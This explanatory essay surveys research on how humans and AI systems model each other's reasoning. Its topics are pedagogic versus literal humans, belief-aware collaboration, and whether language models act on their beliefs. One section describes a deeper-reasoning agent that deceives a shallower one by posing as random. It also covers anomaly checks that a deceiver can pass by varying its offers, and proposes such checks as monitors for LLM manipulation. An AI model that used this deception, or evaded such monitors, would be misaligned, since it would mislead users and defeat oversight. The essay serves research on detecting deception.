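Suppose Ann knows that her assistant learns what she likes by watching her. When she walks past a hare, she may not want it, or she may want it but leave it so that the assistant doesn't conclude that she prefers hares to deer. The assistant sees the same behaviour in both cases, and what it should learn depends on whether she was thinking about how it would interpret her.

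Some alignment proposals assume that people consider what a robot will learn from their actions. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a person and a robot as partners in a game with a shared payoff that only the person knows. The person then has a reason to show the robot what she wants, and the robot can learn faster if it expects her to. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Milli and Dragan asked what happens when a robot wrongly expects a person to teach it.

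### People who act and people who teach

Milli and Dragan call a person literal if she just does what is best for her, and pedagogic if she acts to teach the robot. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes she is teaching. These definitions form levels like those in a level-k model, with the literal person as the starting point.

In one example, a robot that already knows it may use the pavement watches a woman cross a park to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is forbidden, she uses the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal woman uses grass and pavement equally often, while a teaching woman always uses the grass to show that it is allowed.

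Suppose the robot starts with a 50 percent probability that grass is allowed and sees the woman use the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to 0.25 / 0.75, or one-third. A pedagogic robot becomes certain that grass is forbidden, because it assumes she is teaching and would have walked on the grass if she could. If she was literal, she may have used the pavement for no particular reason, and the pedagogic robot is certain of something she didn't mean to tell it.

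We can score the robot's final probability with the quadratic scoring rule, where 1 is a perfect score. The averages are:

| | Literal woman | Teaching woman |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal robot** | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| **Pedagogic robot** | 0.75 | 1 |

The worst combination is the pedagogic robot with the literal woman. Milli and Dragan prove that no other combination can do worse in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff:

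1. With a teaching person, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it best responds to teaching.
2. With a literal robot, a teaching person does at least as well as a literal one, because otherwise her teaching would not be an improvement.
3. With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because it best responds to literal behaviour.

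When the robot is wrong about the person, the pair does at least as well with a literal robot and a teacher as with a pedagogic robot and a literal person. But a literal robot isn't always the better choice. In the park, the pedagogic robot scores higher on average if more than 60 percent of people teach.

### What happened with real teachers

Milli and Dragan tested the theory on data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty for stepping on it, which gives eight possible combinations. The participants knew which colours were safe, and the robot had to infer this from their paths.

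Some participants earned points only for their own path. The others learned that another person would watch their path, apply its lessons to a different grid, and earn them extra points. These teachers were more likely to visit several safe colours, and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles.

As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with the literal group than the literal robot did with the teachers. Even with the teachers, though, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one, a difference that was not significant. In simulations with ideal teachers, the pedagogic robot had done clearly better.

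The real teachers evidently didn't teach as the pedagogic robot's model predicted. The literal model described 30 percent of them better than the teaching model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so the real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify.

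Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted the teachers' moves much better didn't help. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can be better at predicting what people do and worse at inferring what they want. Their proof uses nine observations, which we can picture as nine people walking to a lake or a mill by one of three paths:

| | Left path | Middle path | Right path |
|---|---|---|---|
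| **Going to the lake** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Going to the mill** | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model has these proportions exactly right. Another puts the share of people going to the mill who take the middle path at two-thirds instead of one-third, so it predicts their paths less well. Both models assume that the two destinations are equally popular. When a robot sees someone on the middle path, it infers a 50 percent chance that she is going to the mill if it uses the first model, and 67 percent, which is correct, if it uses the second.

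The second model does better here because its mistake about the paths cancels its mistake about how popular the mill is. With the correct assumption that twice as many people go to the mill, the first model would also give 67 percent. So making one assumption about people more realistic can make the robot's inferences worse if another assumption is still wrong.

### People's beliefs about what an AI is trying to do

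People also watch AI systems and try to work out what they are doing. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, built an AI that takes this into account. In their opening example, a person and an AI who can't talk to each other must fetch a hydrant and an extinguisher, one each, to put out a fire. The hydrant is closer to the person. If the AI predicts that she will fetch it regardless, it makes the long trip to the extinguisher, but if it predicts that she will notice where it is heading, it can go for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to her. In their drawing, this shortens the two routes from 12 and 8 steps to 9 and 7.

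Yu and colleagues adapt level-k to people who make mistakes. Their level-0 player is a neural network trained to imitate how real people move when they ignore their partner. A level-1 person assumes that the AI moves like this level-0 player, and updates her belief about its goal after every move. For example, suppose a level-0 player would step left 60 percent of the time if its goal were a star and 20 percent of the time if its goal were a triangle. If the level-1 person starts out 50 percent sure that the AI wants the star, one step left makes her 75 percent sure, and a second makes her 90 percent sure. Yu and colleagues don't model levels above 1.

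First, 190 online workers each played 30 games on an eight-by-eight grid. The trained network correctly predicted 79 percent of the moves of workers who were not in its training data. A model in which everyone takes the shortest path correctly predicted 45 percent.

Another 300 workers then watched four to eight moves by a player and guessed which of two goals it was heading for. They were right only 55 to 60 percent of the time when the player was not choosing moves to reveal its goal. They did better when the researchers had trained the AI to choose moves from which the belief model could infer its goal, and best when that model assumed imperfect level-0 players, like the real people in the first experiment.

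In the main experiment, 400 workers played with one of five AI designs. The person could reach a star or a triangle, and so could the AI, and they earned a reward only if they reached the same shape without colliding. Before this experiment, Yu and colleagues tested the designs with simulated partners. The average rewards for two of the designs were:

| | AI that models only people's behaviour | AI that also models their beliefs |
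|---|---|---|
| **Partner ignores the AI's goal** | 0.633 | 0.576 |
| **Partner infers the AI's goal** | 0.657 | 0.768 |

The four payoffs are in the order that Milli and Dragan's theorem predicts, and the lowest is where the AI overestimates how much its partner reasons. But compared with making the right assumption, the AI loses more by underestimating its partner's reasoning. It loses 0.11 if it wrongly assumes its partner ignores its goal, and about 0.06 if it wrongly assumes its partner infers the goal. The theorem ranks total payoffs, so it doesn't show which mistake leads to the larger loss. With these numbers, the AI that models beliefs is the better choice if more than about a third of partners try to infer its goal.

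With real people, the AI that modelled beliefs had the highest average team reward and did significantly better than the AI that modelled only behaviour (p < 0.0001). This is good evidence that the design helps in this game, but weaker evidence that people form beliefs as the model describes, because a team can also do better if the AI's moves are just easier to follow. Yu and colleagues note that they tested only grid games and assumed people's habits stay the same, although people may learn to read an AI better as they use it.

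### How a deeper player can mislead a shallower one

In Yu and colleagues' game, the person and the AI want the same thing. When their interests differ, a player who can predict how others will interpret its moves can use that ability to mislead them.

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, show this with computer players in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver accepts, they divide it that way, and if she rejects, neither gets anything. The players are interactive POMDPs, which hold beliefs about the other player's beliefs down to a fixed depth:

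- A simple sender has no model of the receiver. It starts with an offer near 0, offers more after a rejection and offers less after an acceptance. Another kind of simple sender makes random offers.
- A depth-0 receiver knows about these simple senders and works out which kind she faces. If her rejections can raise the offers, she rejects the low ones. If the offers are random, rejecting gains her nothing, so she accepts them all.
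- A depth-1 sender knows how a depth-0 receiver reasons.

The depth-1 sender pretends to be random by opening with a fairly generous offer, which a simple sender that responds to rejections would almost never make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random and starts to accept everything, and the sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver doesn't become suspicious, because a random sender is as likely to produce this sequence as any other.

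The receiver can't recognise the trick by reasoning harder about the possibilities she knows. She would need a model of a sender who has a model of her. That would make her a depth-2 receiver, and a depth-3 sender could then mislead her in the same way. Any player with a finite depth can meet one who reasons further.

### Noticing behaviour that no model explains

Alon and colleagues let the receiver detect that something is wrong without working out what it is. After each round, she makes two checks for every kind of sender she knows about:

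1. Is this pattern of offers typical of that kind of sender?
2. Is her total reward so far within the range she would expect from that kind of sender?

The first check detects the false random sender. If a coin lands heads 12 times in a row, an observer has good reason to suspect it. A fair coin is as likely to produce that exact sequence as any other, at 1 in 4,096, but nearly all the others contain a mixture of heads and tails. Repetitive offers compress unusually well, so the program compresses the sequence of offers like a computer file and compares the result with 200 simulated sequences.

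People can make the second check in ordinary life. Suppose an AI tells Ann that the other hunters turn up 90 percent of the time, but they miss six hunts out of ten. If the AI's figure were right, they would miss six or more hunts in only about one of every 7,000 sets of ten. Ann can stop relying on the AI without knowing whether it lied, misunderstood her or had bad data.

If a kind of sender fails either check, the receiver rules it out for good. Once she has ruled out every kind, she stops using her beliefs about the sender and rejects all further offers. This costs her money too, but a depth-1 sender can predict it and so has a reason to behave better. In one simulation, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40 percent.

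The sender still deceives her, but it has to make higher and more varied offers to pass the checks. Without the defence, she would get about 0.1 per round. The defence's best settings doubled this if the sender was willing to settle for a small share, but most settings left her with less than 0.1 if the sender was greedier, because the game broke down early and both players lost.

The defence also punishes innocent senders. When the offers really were random, the receiver wrongly broke off the game less than half the time with the loosest settings, but almost every time with the strictest. She can tell from the checks that none of her models fits, but not whether the sender is deceiving her or her models are too simple.

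Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar monitor could detect a language model's attempts to manipulate users by comparing its output with what would be expected in context. They tested only simulated players in small games. A receiver in the ultimatum game needs expectations about how three kinds of sender usually behave, while a monitor for a language model would need expectations about honest answers across a vast range of conversations.

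### The cost of modelling others too deeply

Making the shallower player reason more deeply is also risky, because that player may then attribute too much strategy to others. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a friend who walks past Ann in the street without waving. He may not have seen her. If she looks for a deeper explanation, she may decide that he saw her and chose to ignore her, or even that he followed her there to upset her.

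In simulations of the same ultimatum game, a depth-2 receiver does better than a depth-0 receiver against a depth-1 sender, because she expects offers that only look random and can mislead the sender in turn. But she is also slow to trust a sender whose offers really are random. She needs about five rounds to recognise one, while the depth-0 receiver needs two.

Her larger losses come from simple senders who would raise their offers if she refused. She expects any strategic sender to open generously, so when she sees low offers, she wrongly decides that they are random rather than part of a plot. She thinks she can't influence them, so she accepts most of them. The sender then has no reason to offer more, and she never sees the evidence that would correct her mistake.

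Alon and colleagues propose this kind of over-modelling as a possible mechanism for paranoia. They tested it only in simulations, so their results show that it could produce false suspicion, but not that it does so in people. The results also suggest that an AI system built to expect clever deception may misread users who have no strategy.

### Do language models act on beliefs?

If a language model guesses 22 in the guessing game, it may have predicted that the other players will guess 33, or it may have learned the number from one of the many texts about this game. Some researchers say that language models reason strategically, and two recent studies test this claim in different ways.

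In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) separate strategic thinking into forming a belief about the opponent, evaluating the possible actions, and choosing one. They tested eight models on the guessing game, the 11–20 game and a new game with six actions per player and no story. The new game made it harder for a model to succeed by recalling a published answer.

They first told each model how many steps its opponent would reason and checked whether the model chose the best response. Most models could find the best response even against opponents who reasoned many steps. Many of the failures in the guessing game were arithmetic errors.

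When the models were then free to choose in the guessing game, most of them usually stopped at level 3 or 4, although they had shown that they could go further. Some reasoned past the level they finally chose before returning to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 37 percent of its runs in thinking mode. This suggests that the models stopped because of what they expected from their opponents, not because they had reached a limit.

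The models also changed their play when the researchers changed the description of the opponent. The table shows the level that each model chose most often in the guessing game, where "equilibrium" means that it went straight to the equilibrium reasoning that leads to 0:

| Model | Against a human | Against a language model | Against an expert | Against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI o3** | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
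| **OpenAI o3-mini** | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking** | 2 | 4 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 3 | 4 | 4 | equilibrium |
| **DeepSeek R1** | 2 | 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| **DeepSeek V3** | 4 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| **Qwen 3 32B** | 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| **Mistral Small 3.2** | 2 | equilibrium | 5 | equilibrium |

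These results show choices that match a belief, but they don't measure the belief separately. The researchers supplied the belief in the first test and inferred it in the others from the model's choice and written reasoning, which they acknowledge may not be a complete record of how the model reached its answer. The differences between opponents also come from the guessing game, which the models could have read about during training.

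Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for beliefs inside the models. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three kinds of game with hidden information:

- repeated games with two actions per player, where the model has to work out how often its opponent chooses each action
- a version of poker with three players and 20 cards
- a word game in which all players but one know a secret word and try to identify the one who doesn't

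Just before a model chose its action, the researchers recorded its internal state, a long list of numbers. They trained a probe, a simple formula for predicting the hidden fact from those numbers. They also asked the model for the hidden fact in words. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a different kind of probe.

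A model's internal state can contain better information about its opponent than its answers do. Part of this gap may come from the method, because the probes were trained on many games with the correct answers, while the model had to answer without that training. The probes were also less accurate when the hidden fact took several steps to work out.

Information inside a system is not necessarily a belief. A forester can read past droughts from a tree's rings, but the tree doesn't believe anything about the weather. Calling information inside a model a belief is more reasonable if the information also guides what the model does. Sobotka and colleagues tested whether it did by altering the models' internal states to favour a particular belief, and the models' actions changed surprisingly little. The models also often failed to choose the best response to the belief the probe had found, partly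 because they tended to pick whichever action came first in the list.

The two studies tested different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether language models best respond to their beliefs. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli put the belief into the instructions, and most of their models followed it. Sobotka and colleagues also found that a belief written in the instructions influenced actions more than one present only in the model's internal state, although neither led to consistently higher payoffs. In their repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues told the model to reply with only a single letter, so it couldn't write out its reasoning first. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

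### Can language models replace human subjects?

Human subjects in the same game hold different beliefs and often fail to act on them. A language model that best responds to a stated belief might be a useful adviser, but to stand in for a person in an experiment, it also needs to reproduce people's disagreements and mistakes.

The models that Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested varied much less. The equilibrium of their 11–20 game requires players to choose at random among several numbers, but the models mostly repeated one number or a few, even when the researchers raised the setting that controls output randomness. When the reasoning became complicated, the models used shortcuts, such as choosing the lowest or highest number available. These shortcuts differed between models and didn't match known human biases.

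Matching the average human level wouldn't be enough either. When a language model plays level 2 against a human, its choice is aimed at doing well against people, which may not be what a person would choose in its place. An experimenter could ask the model to predict how people will choose, then compare its predictions with real choices in games that can't have been in its training data. A language model that passed this test could still fail, like a level-k model, to predict what people will do after they learn something new about their opponents.
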